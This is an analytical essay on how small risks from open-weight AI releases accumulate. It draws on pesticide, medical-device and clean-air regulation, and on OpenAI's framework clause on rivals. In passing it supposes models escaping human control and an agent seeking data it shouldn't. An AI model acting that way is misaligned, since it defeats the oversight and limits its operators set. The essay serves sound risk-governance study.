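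At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union said they would define thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in France. Neither the EU's later code of practice nor California's law sets a maximum added likelihood of harm. The UN panel, whose mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, describes developers restricting models that exceed limits the developers defined themselves. The call for common action came from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, when the panel's report came out in July 2026. He told governments "do not wait" and warned that governments and people would have less say the longer AI advanced without shared rules (UN News, 2026).

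A body for AI could work like the ICRP, whose advice on radiation most countries follow voluntarily. It could recommend a maximum added risk, explain its reasoning, and leave each government to enforce the limit. It would also have to share its testing, because the UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

Voluntary adoption works for radiation because a country that follows the advice protects the people near its own reactors, whatever other countries do. But a single country that allows a dangerous release of model weights exposes everyone else. The British committee is seeking evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it wants Britain to pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. The convention would cover most of the leading models only if both the United States and China joined.

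## Adding up risks that are each small

Even if an international convention set a sensible risk limit for each release of model weights, the total risk could still grow too large. Regulators and developers usually judge one product, one hazard and one company at a time, but people face all of these risks at once.

### People, hazards and developers

The hypothetical model M adds a yearly risk of death of only 1 in 40 million for the average person, but this amounts to 200 expected deaths a year worldwide. *Against 'Individual Risk'* (Adler, 2005) criticises American agencies, including the EPA, the FDA and the NRC, for basing decisions on the risk to one person. Adler, a legal scholar, wants them to use population risk (the number of deaths a hazard causes) or another measure that accounts for how many people are exposed. Collective dose is such a measure for radiation. A limit on individual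 risk can protect a small village, but it helps little with M, whose victims could be anywhere.

Risks from different hazards also add up. Suppose a regulator allows a release to add at most 10 expected deaths a year from each of biological attacks, hacking and manipulation. A model that adds 8, 7 and 6 is within all three limits, but it adds 21 expected deaths a year in total.

Several developers may also release models in the same year. If each model has some chance of causing a disaster, and these chances are independent, then:

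**chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

Here p₁ is the chance for one model, p₂ the chance for another, and so on. With ten models at 1% each, the formula gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%. Adding the chances gives 10%, which is close enough. With 100 models, the formula gives 63% and addition gives 100%, which is wrong because all 100 models might be harmless.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) suggests that a developer treat its risk tolerance as a budget and divide it among capabilities. A developer that wants to focus on coding, for example, could give it a larger share. This would stop one company from counting each hazard separately. But if ten companies each gave themselves a budget of 1% a year and used all of it, the yearly chance of a disaster would still be 9.6%.

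*Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) applies the same formula to an AI agent with many skills, each of which might lead it to seek data it shouldn't. Many low risks can push the total towards 100%, so the paper adjusts the formula for how often the agent uses each skill. For 100 equally used skills with a 2% risk each, the adjustment lowers the result from 87% to 2%. The lower figure is a kind of average, which is useful for comparing agents but would be a poor way to judge open models. It would stay at 2% however many of them developers released.

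The risks may also not be independent. A footnote to *marginal risk is bs* points out that AI developers use similar technology, so their models may well fail for the same reason. Compared with independent risks, a shared flaw makes a disaster less likely but potentially much larger. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a common training method is unsafe, in which case all ten models escape human control. The chance of at least one escape is then 1%, instead of 9.6% if the risks were independent. But the chance of all ten escaping is also 1%, instead of one in a hundred billion billion. The expected number of escapes is 0.1 in both cases.

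### Substitutes and complements

The formula also assumes that each model causes harm separately, but an attacker can use several models together. How much risk a second model adds then depends on whether it provides help that the first does not.

Suppose a group has to grow a pathogen and then prepare it as a weapon, and has a 1% chance of succeeding at each step without AI. Its chance of completing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Model A raises the chance of growing the pathogen to 10%. Model B is a substitute for Model A if it gives the same help, and a complement if it instead raises the chance of preparing the weapon to 10%.

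| Models available | Chance of success if A and B are substitutes | Chance of success if A and B are complements |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A only | 10 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| B only | 10 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Both | 10 in 10,000 | 100 in 10,000 |

Tested alone, each of the two models raises the risk by 9 in 10,000, so adding the results gives an increase of 18 in 10,000. The real increase is 9 if the models are substitutes and 99 if they are complements.

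If A is already public, B's developer could discover that B adds 90 in 10,000, but only by letting testers use both models. If the developers publish in the same week without telling each other, each will probably report an increase of 9 in 10,000.

Real models are usually partly substitutes for each other and partly complements. If two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks and their failures are independent, at least one of them can solve about 84 of the tasks. An evaluator who saw only the equal scores might call them substitutes, although an attacker with both could do considerably more than with either one. Developers could check for this with little extra work by publishing which tasks each model solved as well as its score. Such differences led Williams and colleagues to doubt that criminals would gain nothing from combining two models.

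Interactions make it hard to divide a risk budget in advance. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a budget for a single AI system, with separate amounts for its datasets, hardware and models. It notes that the component risks may add up to less than the risk of the whole system, so the budget has to cover the difference. For the two complementary models, the difference is 99 − 18 = 81 in 10,000, so setting aside a tenth of the budget for interactions would be far too little.

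### What counts as one risk

Suppose a regulator ignores any release that adds less than one expected death a year. A developer whose model would add five could instead publish a weaker base model and nine add-ons. If each of the ten added half an expected death a year, all would be exempt, though users could download and combine them. The developer might not intend to evade the rule, since companies often publish models in parts. Almost any risk looks negligible if divided finely enough, so a rule that exempts small risks needs a principle for deciding what counts as one risk.

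The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed two versions of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), one of which concerns small chances. In his example, each of a nuclear reactor's components has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe. An engineer who ignored every chance that small would ignore all of them, but with 1,000 such components in each of 100 reactors, there would be a catastrophe about every ten days.

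In Parfit's other case, a thousand torturers each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. Together they cause severe pain, yet each torturer can truthfully claim that no victim would have noticed if he had not pressed his button. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no perceptible difference by itself. This is a strong reply to a developer whose only defence is that its contribution is small. It is less useful for setting a limit, because someone still has to decide which acts belong to the set.

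Lundgren and Stefánsson argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020) that this decision leaves no acceptable version of the rule. They point out that whether a probability is negligible depends on how many people are exposed. A one-in-a-trillion risk of death may seem negligible today, but in a population of 10²⁰ it would mean 100 million expected deaths. A sensible threshold therefore has to depend on a context that someone must choose.

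Suppose town councils may ignore a one-in-a-million risk of death if it affects no more than 10,000 people. A chemical company sells a product that imposes this risk on everyone in 500 towns of 10,000 people each. Each council expects 0.01 deaths in its town, so all 500 ignore the product, even though the expected number of deaths across all 5 million people is five and the chance that at least one person dies is over 99%.

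A national regulator could consider all 500 towns together. But by the same reasoning it should also consider future residents and the other chemicals it will approve later, and nobody can predict all of those. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the rule either leads decision-makers to ignore deaths they shouldn't or requires an analysis they can't carry out in practice. Requiring such an analysis would undermine the rule's main attraction, which is that it saves effort.

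They also object to ignoring small risks completely. Two playground paints might be identical except that one has a tiny chance of causing cancer in children with a rare condition. A rule that ignores this chance ranks the paints equally, although the safer one is plainly better.

The best defence of the rule is practical. Aven and Seif called it a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice", in a response that Stefánsson and Lundgren later answered in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). If removing tiny risks generally costs more than it is worth, ignoring them will often lead to the same decisions as a full cost-benefit analysis, with much less work. The playground example isn't a serious problem for this version of the rule, because an official can decline to investigate a tiny risk and still pick the safer paint when it costs nothing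 extra.

The objection about local decisions is harder to answer, but a regulator could meet much of it by first setting a limit on total risk. Suppose it is willing to overlook one expected death a year from small releases and expects at most 200 such releases. It could exempt any release that adds less than 0.005 expected deaths and stop granting exemptions after the 200th. It would then only have to count exemptions, even if its forecast of the number of releases was wrong. The IAEA used similar reasoning when it kept its exemption level for each radiation source low because one person might be exposed to several. The total risk could still exceed the limit if exempt models added more risk in combination than they did separately, so the regulator would have to check some of them together.

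This version of the rule counts small risks against a fixed allowance instead of ignoring them. American law has treated pesticides in roughly this way since 1996.

### The pesticide risk cup

Before the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, the EPA could set a safe limit for each pesticide on each food without considering how much a child took in altogether. The Act requires two kinds of addition, which the EPA Office of Inspector General (2006) reviewed in a report on the law's effects. For each pesticide, the EPA must now add up exposure from food, drinking water and home use to get the aggregate exposure. It must also consider together all pesticides that share what the law calls a "common mechanism of toxicity". Under this rule, pesticides count as one risk if they harm the same organ or tissue through essentially the same sequence of biochemical events, regardless of who makes them or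 which crops farmers spray with them.

The EPA calls the total a "risk cup." *Organophosphates and the Risk Cup*, a guide in the American farm-safety database NASD, explains that if the cup is too full, the agency has to reduce the amounts of pesticide it allows on food.

Organophosphates, a family of insecticides, were the first group to go through this process. They block an enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine, a chemical that carries signals between nerves, so acetylcholine builds up and overstimulates the nervous system. The EPA's *Organophosphorus Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2006) describes how the agency put dozens of these chemicals on one scale. The agency chose methamidophos as the reference because the data on it were good, and measured how strongly each of the others blocked the enzyme in the brains of female rats. A given amount of a pesticide half as potent as methamidophos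 counts as half that amount of methamidophos.

Suppose a daily dose of 100 micrograms of methamidophos per kilogram of body weight reduces the enzyme's activity by 10%. The EPA wanted exposure to be at least 100 times lower than that dose, so the cup would hold 1 microgram per kilogram a day. The table shows a hypothetical child's exposure to methamidophos and three other organophosphates.

| Source | Daily intake (micrograms per kg) | Potency compared with methamidophos | Equivalent dose |
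|---|---|---|---|
| Methamidophos on beans | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Pesticide X on fruit | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Pesticide Y in drinking water | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Pesticide Z from a pest strip at home | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 1.2 |

Exposure from each source alone is at least 250 times below the dose that affects the enzyme. Combined exposure is only 83 times below it, which is too small a margin. Banning the pest strip would bring the total down to 0.8 of the limit and the margin up to 125.

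The EPA applied a further factor of up to ten for children. It reduced this factor for some pesticides after comparing their effects on young and adult rats, but kept the full ten where it lacked such data. It combined the results with surveys of what people ate, measurements of residues in food, and estimates for water and homes. It then looked at the most exposed person in every thousand.

For food, the margin ranged from 99 for children aged three to five to 300 for teenagers. When the agency used only the newest residue data, the younger group's margin rose to 103. The clearest problem was in southern Florida, where farmers used the insecticide phorate on sugarcane and models predicted that it would reach drinking water for about 16 days a year. The assessment gives the margin for young children there as about 80 in one passage and 61 in another.

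The EPA nevertheless found a reasonable certainty of no harm for everyone. It treated 99 as equivalent to 100, which is hard to dispute. For Florida, it argued that the water estimate was much too high, because the estimate assumed that farmers applied all the phorate on the same day and ignored how quickly chlorine breaks the chemical down. The agency also required water monitoring to confirm this. These are good reasons, but a limit constrains less if the regulator re-examines its cautious assumptions only when the total risk exceeds it.

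By then the EPA had already restricted many organophosphates, with measures ranging from lower application rates to bans on particular uses. Most of the reductions came from its reviews of individual pesticides, so the cumulative assessment mainly confirmed that those cuts were large enough. It was still worth doing, because no review of a single pesticide could have shown that. But it was finished ten years after the law passed, even though toxicologists already understood these chemicals well.

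Which chemicals belonged in the group also remained debatable. Another family of insecticides, the N-methyl carbamates, blocks the same enzyme by a somewhat different reaction, and the EPA assessed it separately. A child could therefore be close to both limits without either total showing this.

### A shared allowance for open weights

An equivalent for open-weight models would cap the total harm they may add, and each release would use up part of that allowance. This would require a common unit for measuring harm, someone to administer the cap, and a rule for dividing the allowance among releases.

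Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines, so their figures can't simply be added up. Percentage increases in different risks can't be added either, since a 10% rise in biological risk and a 10% rise in cybercrime don't make a 20% rise in total risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms, such as expected deaths, which would at least make addition possible. Financial losses would still need either a separate limit or a monetary value assigned to each death.

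The EPA's potency scale doesn't transfer well to models, because a second dose of methamidophos adds to the first, whereas a second copy of the same model adds almost no risk. The regulator would have to estimate the risk from the whole set of open models with and without the new one, and attribute the difference to the developer. Grouping models by the harm they make possible would be the closest equivalent to grouping pesticides by a common mechanism. A model that helps with growing pathogens and one that helps with preparing them would then belong to the same group, even if they had no abilities in common.

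Someone has to track the total risk across releases and be able to refuse a release that would push it over the limit. No one currently does this for open weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies its zones to one release at a time and leaves it to developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

American air-quality law shows how the owner of an allowance can lose track of how much has been used. In areas with clean air, the law allows some pollutants to rise by a fixed amount, called an increment, above a baseline. The baseline is the level when the first large polluter in the area applies for a permit, and later applicants share what remains of the increment. Stensvaag (2006), in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, found that regulators rarely measured or recorded the baseline. They relied largely on computer models, which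 industry preferred because monitoring took a year and cost money. Stensvaag concluded that officials ran the system to maximise industrial growth. An owner of an AI allowance would face similar pressure, and should publish its estimate of the existing risk before approving anything.

The owner would also have less control than the EPA, which can make room in the risk cup by banning a use, because nobody can recover the share of the allowance that a published model has used. A dangerous model released by a foreign developer outside the scheme would also use up some of the allowance. A careful owner would therefore keep part of the allowance in reserve.

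**Division.** The simplest rule is first come, first served, but it can waste the allowance. Suppose the total is 20 expected deaths a year and three developers want to publish models that are neither substitutes nor complements:

| Developer | Expected deaths a year | Benefit a year | Benefit per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | $300 million | $20 million |
| B | 10 | $400 million | $40 million |
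| C | 10 | $350 million | $35 million |

If A applies first, neither B nor C fits in the remaining 5, and the public gets $300 million in benefits. Approving B and C instead would use exactly 20 and provide $750 million.

Granting allowances first come, first served would also give companies another reason to rush. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Each gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In one version of the model, racing at full speed leads to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Competition for the lead accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing, and the shared danger accounts for the rest.

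Openness might reduce racing between companies. In Gan's model, if all companies publish their findings immediately, none can get ahead, so they slow to the pace they would choose together. This result doesn't apply when one company publishes weights while its rivals keep their methods secret.

Equal shares would remove the reward for speed, but in the example each developer's share would be 6.7 expected deaths, too few for any of them to publish. Letting developers trade their shares would help, although a company could then split itself in two to claim a second share. An auction would favour models that earn money for their developers, but much of the value of open weights goes to people who download them free. Choosing models by public benefit would avoid this, but developers would have a reason to exaggerate the benefits, so the regulator would need its own estimates.

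Whichever rule it chose, the regulator could collect applications for several months and judge them together. Developers would gain nothing by applying a week before a rival, and testers could look for complementary models before any of them were public. If two applicants submitted models A and B from the two-step attack, the regulator could approve only one and limit the increase to 9 in 10,000 instead of 99 in 10,000.

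If the regulator approved both models, it would have to decide how much of the increase to assign to each. Whichever model it counted first would appear to add 9, and the other 90. Gan deals with a similar problem by averaging over both orders, which here would assign 49.5 to each developer. For substitutes, the same method would assign 4.5 to each. This is fair to the applicants, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly, from 32 for five models to 1,024 for ten. A regulator would probably have to limit its tests to the combinations that seemed most dangerous.

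## How a relative test loosens as models improve

Even if a regulator judges every batch of models together, the total risk can still climb if it compares each batch with whatever is already public. Suppose the hypothetical model M adds 0.02 percentage points to a yearly risk of 0.40%. Releasing M raises the baseline to 0.42%, and the next developer's model can then add another 0.02 points and look just as harmless. This is called the ratchet effect, where a relative limit loosens because each approved release becomes part of the next baseline.

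Suppose a rule allows an increase of up to 0.05 percentage points, and ten developers publish models one after another, each adding 0.02. The table shows the limit applied first to the increase over the latest baseline, then to the increase over a baseline frozen at 0.40%.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Increase over the latest baseline | Increase over the frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
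| First | 0.40% | 0.42% | 0.02, passes | 0.02, passes |
| Second | 0.42% | 0.44% | 0.02, passes | 0.04, passes |
| Third | 0.44% | 0.46% | 0.02, passes | 0.06, fails |
| Tenth | 0.58% | 0.60% | 0.02, passes | 0.20, fails |

With the moving baseline, all ten pass. Together they add 2,000 expected deaths a year, though no single developer adds more than 200. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that increases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk even if each one appears acceptable.

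The risk climbs faster if the rule limits the percentage increase. M raises the existing risk by 5%. If ten successive releases each do the same, the total reaches 0.65% (0.40 × 1.05¹⁰), and the tenth release adds 0.031 percentage points, about 1.5 times as much as the first.

The risk ratchets up only if each model is a little more dangerous than the ones before it, or adds risk in some other way. Ten interchangeable models would leave the risk close to 0.42%. But a relative test doesn't account for earlier increases, so the tenth developer's calculation looks the same whether the risk has been stable for years or has risen by half.

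### Small steps and one careless developer

A test that compares new models with the strongest open model looks safer, because releasing a weaker model can't raise the baseline. DeepSeek's lowest tier works this way. If applied strictly, such a rule would never loosen through approved releases alone.

Most developers tolerate some added risk, ruling out only a "material" or "substantial" increase. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60% on a biology test and each new release may score two points more than the last, a difference testers would usually dismiss as noise. After ten releases, the best score could reach 80%. By the standard formula, a tester needs about 9,300 questions per model to distinguish 60% from 62%, but only about 80 to distinguish 60% from 80%. It would therefore be safer and much easier to compare each new model with the original than with the previous one.

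OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on a comparison with existing models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write that this may seem sensible but rests on "a moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

Testing requirements can loosen in the same way. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls for the most intensive evaluation when an open model exceeds the best closed models, and allows simplified evaluation when it is well below them. A model that needs an outside audit this year might need only a simplified evaluation in two years, with the same abilities, because closed models have improved. The framework also has fixed red lines, but a simplified evaluation is less likely to discover that a model has crossed one.

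A single careless developer can raise the baseline much further than a series of small steps. Suppose five companies promise not to exceed the strongest open model, which scores 60%. A sixth, with no such promise, publishes a model that scores 75% after hardly any testing. The five may now release models that score up to 75% without breaking their promises. Their rule has become looser even though none of them has lowered its standards, and it will stay that way because nobody can recall the sixth company's weights.

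In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to open. In their example, Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially dangerous in biology and related fields, but by July 2025 DeepSeek's open model R1 was ahead of it on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that general scores don't show that R1 was equally dangerous, but a rule based on overall ability would have treated R1 as the new baseline.

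A rule can block this route by excluding unsafe models as references, as the European code of practice does. That works only if someone has tested the careless developer's model well enough to know it is unsafe.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

A rival's carelessness can also affect the safeguards on closed models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, considers what to do if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

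- It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the policy, mentions only a rival that releases such a system. Under the policy itself, a rival that develops one without releasing it could also trigger the clause.

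OpenAI's defence is that such a rival would raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Suppose 1,000 criminals a year want help from a closed model and its safeguards stop 950 of them. If an equally capable open model appears, most of the 950 can download it instead. The safeguards then prevent few attacks, while still refusing some legitimate requests from biologists and security researchers. This reasoning about marginal risk is sound if the open model is a substitute. If 200 of the 950 can't run a large model or don't know about it, the safeguards still stop those 200.

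The third condition is meant to prevent "a race to the bottom on safety", but it still lets companies weaken their safeguards a great deal. If three companies each stop 95% of harmful requests and a fourth stops 10%, the three could all drop to 11% and still be more protective than the fourth. If the rival's model is open-weight, users can remove its safeguards entirely, so almost any safeguard would be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would then limit the companies, and it too is a marginal test with a moving baseline, because each company would judge its own change against a world in which the harmful help was already available.

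Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects more generally that the policy doesn't say how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". Without a stated level of certainty, outsiders would find it hard to check whether lowered safeguards were still more protective than a rival's.

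Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The policy does not specify how much weight this carries, and OpenAI is required to announce a change only if it makes the change under the clause.

Elsewhere, the same policy uses a fixed baseline. Its High threshold in biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release therefore can't change whether OpenAI's model is High, but it can change what OpenAI has to do about a High model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, uses the same baseline.

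The clause may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the policy because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version when it classified Astra as the company's first model with Critical hacking ability. OpenAI had meanwhile become stricter in at least one respect. It made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, and this monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. A company allowed to relax its safeguards will not necessarily do so, but the permission matters most when competition is fierce and safeguards are expensive.

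### A hip implant and its ancestors

American medical device law has relied on comparisons with earlier products since 1976. The maker of a new high-risk device normally has to provide evidence that it is safe and effective. But under a procedure called 510(k), a company can show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market (the predicate). The device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The predicate may also have reached the market through comparison with an earlier device, and so on back to products sold before 1976, most of which the FDA had never reviewed.

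DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, used this route for the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The company did not have to run a clinical trial first. In many patients the surfaces shed particles of cobalt and chromium that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the implant in August 2010, after records from England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. By then, surgeons had implanted about 93,000 ASR hips worldwide, including a related version that was never approved in the United States.

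*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the chain of comparisons behind the device, which included 95 devices and went back more than five decades. The chain included early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because too many failed. A failed design could therefore help a later one qualify, since the procedure assessed whether devices were alike, not how well the earlier ones had worked.

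Small differences can build up along such a chain. Suppose 3% of the first hips fail within five years, and each new design fails 10% more often than its predicate. Ordinary laboratory tests would not reveal a change from 3% to 3.3%. After ten generations the failure rate would be 7.8% (3 × 1.1¹⁰), even though each design closely resembles the one before it.

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine reviewed the procedure at the FDA's request. Its report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, concluded that comparing a new device with an earlier one generally could not establish that the new one was safe and effective, because nobody had systematically assessed the devices at the start of the chain. The report recommended replacing the procedure. The FDA kept it, but in 2016 began requiring makers of metal-on-metal total hip replacements to submit direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

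The FDA had reasons to keep the procedure. Thousands of devices go through it each year, most without serious trouble, and full trials for every improved syringe or scanner would delay useful products. A moving baseline can also make a rule stricter if new products are usually safer than their predecessors. In 2018 the FDA wanted to push companies towards newer predicates, because newer devices often have better safety features and almost a fifth of cleared devices relied on predicates more than ten years old. Newer open-weight models, however, are usually more capable, so comparing new models with recent ones tends to loosen the rule.

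National registries recorded repeat hip operations, so doctors noticed the implant's failures within a few years and could stop using it. No comparable register exists for crimes committed with open models, and recalling the weights would not work.

### A fixed date and a ceiling for clean air

American clean-air law avoids the ratchet by measuring the pollution increase allowed in each area from a fixed baseline date. In 1977 Congress wanted to stop places with clean air from gradually becoming as dirty as the law allowed. If regulators had measured each new factory's effect against the air quality on the day it applied for a permit, every factory could have added a little more pollution.

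The yearly average level of nitrogen dioxide, a gas from engines and power stations, may rise by up to 25 micrograms per cubic metre in most areas, and by up to 2.5 in large national parks and wilderness areas. It must also stay below a national ceiling of about 100, even if an area has not used up its permitted increase.

In a town with a baseline of 30, where each new factory would add 4, six factories would add 24 and stay within the limit on the increase, but a seventh would bring the increase to 28 and exceed it. Without that limit, the town would have room for 17 factories under the ceiling. In a city with a baseline of 85, the ceiling allows only three factories, which would raise the level to 97, because a fourth would take it to 101.

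Stensvaag found that air regulators rarely measured their baselines. A regulator of open-weight models could do better, because the weights of today's models will still be available in ten years. Testers in 2036 could run the models of 2026 on the same tests as new models and compare the results. That would preserve a baseline for what models can do, but not for how many people wanted to misuse them in 2026.

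### When defences improve

The added risk from a given model can also fall. If companies that make synthetic DNA screened their orders better, the existing risk might drop from 0.40% to 0.20%, and M might add 0.01 points instead of 0.02. Thinking Machines Lab argues for staged releases on the grounds that a model held back today can become less risky as the world changes. It would be wrong to withhold M forever because of a danger that no longer existed.

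But a developer should have to show that defences have improved. Thinking Machines Lab itself wants each stage to widen access only when the evidence supports it. That evidence is thin. Bengio and colleagues found that procedures for responding to cyberattacks were relatively mature, but that there was little concrete evidence of how well most protective measures work against harms from AI. They also cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the advantage that AI can now give defenders against hacking as "potentially temporary".

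For DNA screening, the evidence could come from test orders. If investigators secretly ordered 50 dangerous sequences and suppliers caught 45, the catch rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. A cautious regulator would use the lower bound of 79% and check whether the five failures came from the same supplier, since a criminal who found that supplier could avoid the screening.

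Defences can get worse again. A government may cut the budget for disease monitoring, or suppliers may stop screening once public attention moves on. If a regulator approved M because of the screening, M would remain public after the screening stopped. The evidence therefore has to show that the improvement will last at least as long as M is likely to be useful to attackers.

Someone also has to decide who benefits from better defences. If the limit is 0.45% and the risk has fallen to 0.20%, developers could publish 25 models that each add 0.01 percentage points, which would bring the risk back above where it started. If the government paid for the screening to protect the public, it could lower the limit as the risk fell to preserve some of the improvement.

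### Five remedies compared

The table compares the relative rule with five alternatives on the same ten models. It also shows what happens if a foreign developer not bound by the rules has already published a model that raised the risk from 0.40% to 0.52%. The "copy" in the last column is a new model so similar to the foreign one that it adds no risk.

| Rule | How many of the ten pass | Risk afterwards | How many pass after the foreign release | Does a copy pass? |
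|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative test: each model adds at most 0.05 points to the latest risk | 10 | 0.60% | 10 | Yes |
| Frozen baseline: total risk stays within 0.05 points of 0.40% | 2 | 0.44% | 0 | No |
| Absolute cap: total risk stays at or below 0.50% | 5 | 0.50% | 0 | No |
| Cumulative allowance: approved models together add at most 0.05 points | 2 | 0.44% | 2 | Yes |
| Joint test: each model adds at most 0.03 points and the total stays at or below 0.45%, but models that add less than 0.005 pass at any total | 2 | 0.44% | 0 | Yes |
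| Periodic review: the relative test, with a check against the frozen baseline after every fourth release | 4 | 0.48% | 4 | Yes, until the review |

The numbers in the first column are choices, and a looser cap or a larger allowance would allow more models to be released. The rules differ more fundamentally in how the foreign release affects them and in what a regulator has to measure.

A **frozen baseline** stops the test from loosening, but it can bar releases that add nothing to the current risk. After the foreign release, a careful company could not publish a copy of that model, even though criminals would gain nothing from it. Hospitals and universities that needed open weights would have to use the careless developer's model, which would face no competition from safer companies. The rule would also treat the 0.40% that existed on the starting date as acceptable, even though no one had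 argued that it was.

An **absolute cap** requires the regulator to justify the total risk it allows, rather than take the existing level as given. A frozen baseline with a fixed allowance is in effect a cap of 0.45%, but a regulator can apply it by comparing new models with old ones. To apply a true cap, the regulator has to estimate the total risk, which is much harder. If the real figure were 0.10% instead of 0.40%, there would be room for 20 models like M, but if it were 0.80%, the risk would exceed the cap before the first one was released. The middle half of forecasters' estimates for a major outbreak covered a wider range than 0.10% to 0.80%.

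With a **cumulative allowance**, the regulator adds up the increases from the models it approves. A copy uses none of the allowance, so it can be released. But the regulator doesn't count the foreign release, and two more models like M would raise the risk to 0.56%. The total also leaves out increases too small for testers to detect. If 20 models each added 0.005 points but testers recorded zero, the risk would rise by 0.10 points without using any of the allowance. The regulator would also need a fair way to divide the allowance among developers.

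The **joint test**, modelled on the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, handles the foreign release best because it lets the copy through and stops models that would make a bad situation worse. The regulator has to estimate the increase for every model, and also the total for models that add a noticeable amount. Because small increases are exempt, risk can still ratchet up, though more slowly. For example, 20 models that each add 0.004 points would together add 0.08.

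**Periodic review** takes the least work, because developers can use simple comparisons between reviews. But by the first review, four models are public and the risk exceeds the limit by 0.03 points, or 300 expected deaths a year. A regulator can't reverse that. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which recommends periodic reviews, accepts that if a published model later proves unacceptably dangerous, only responses by the wider ecosystem remain. More frequent reviews would reduce the overshoot but take more work.

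The joint test and periodic review could each catch increases in risk that the other misses. The regulator would apply the joint test to each release, and once a year it would test all the exempted models together against the archived models from the starting year. If the small increases had added up to more than it was willing to accept, it would lower or suspend the exemption. It would have to keep the original starting year, because if it adopted 0.48% as its new baseline after one review, it could accept 0.56% at the next.
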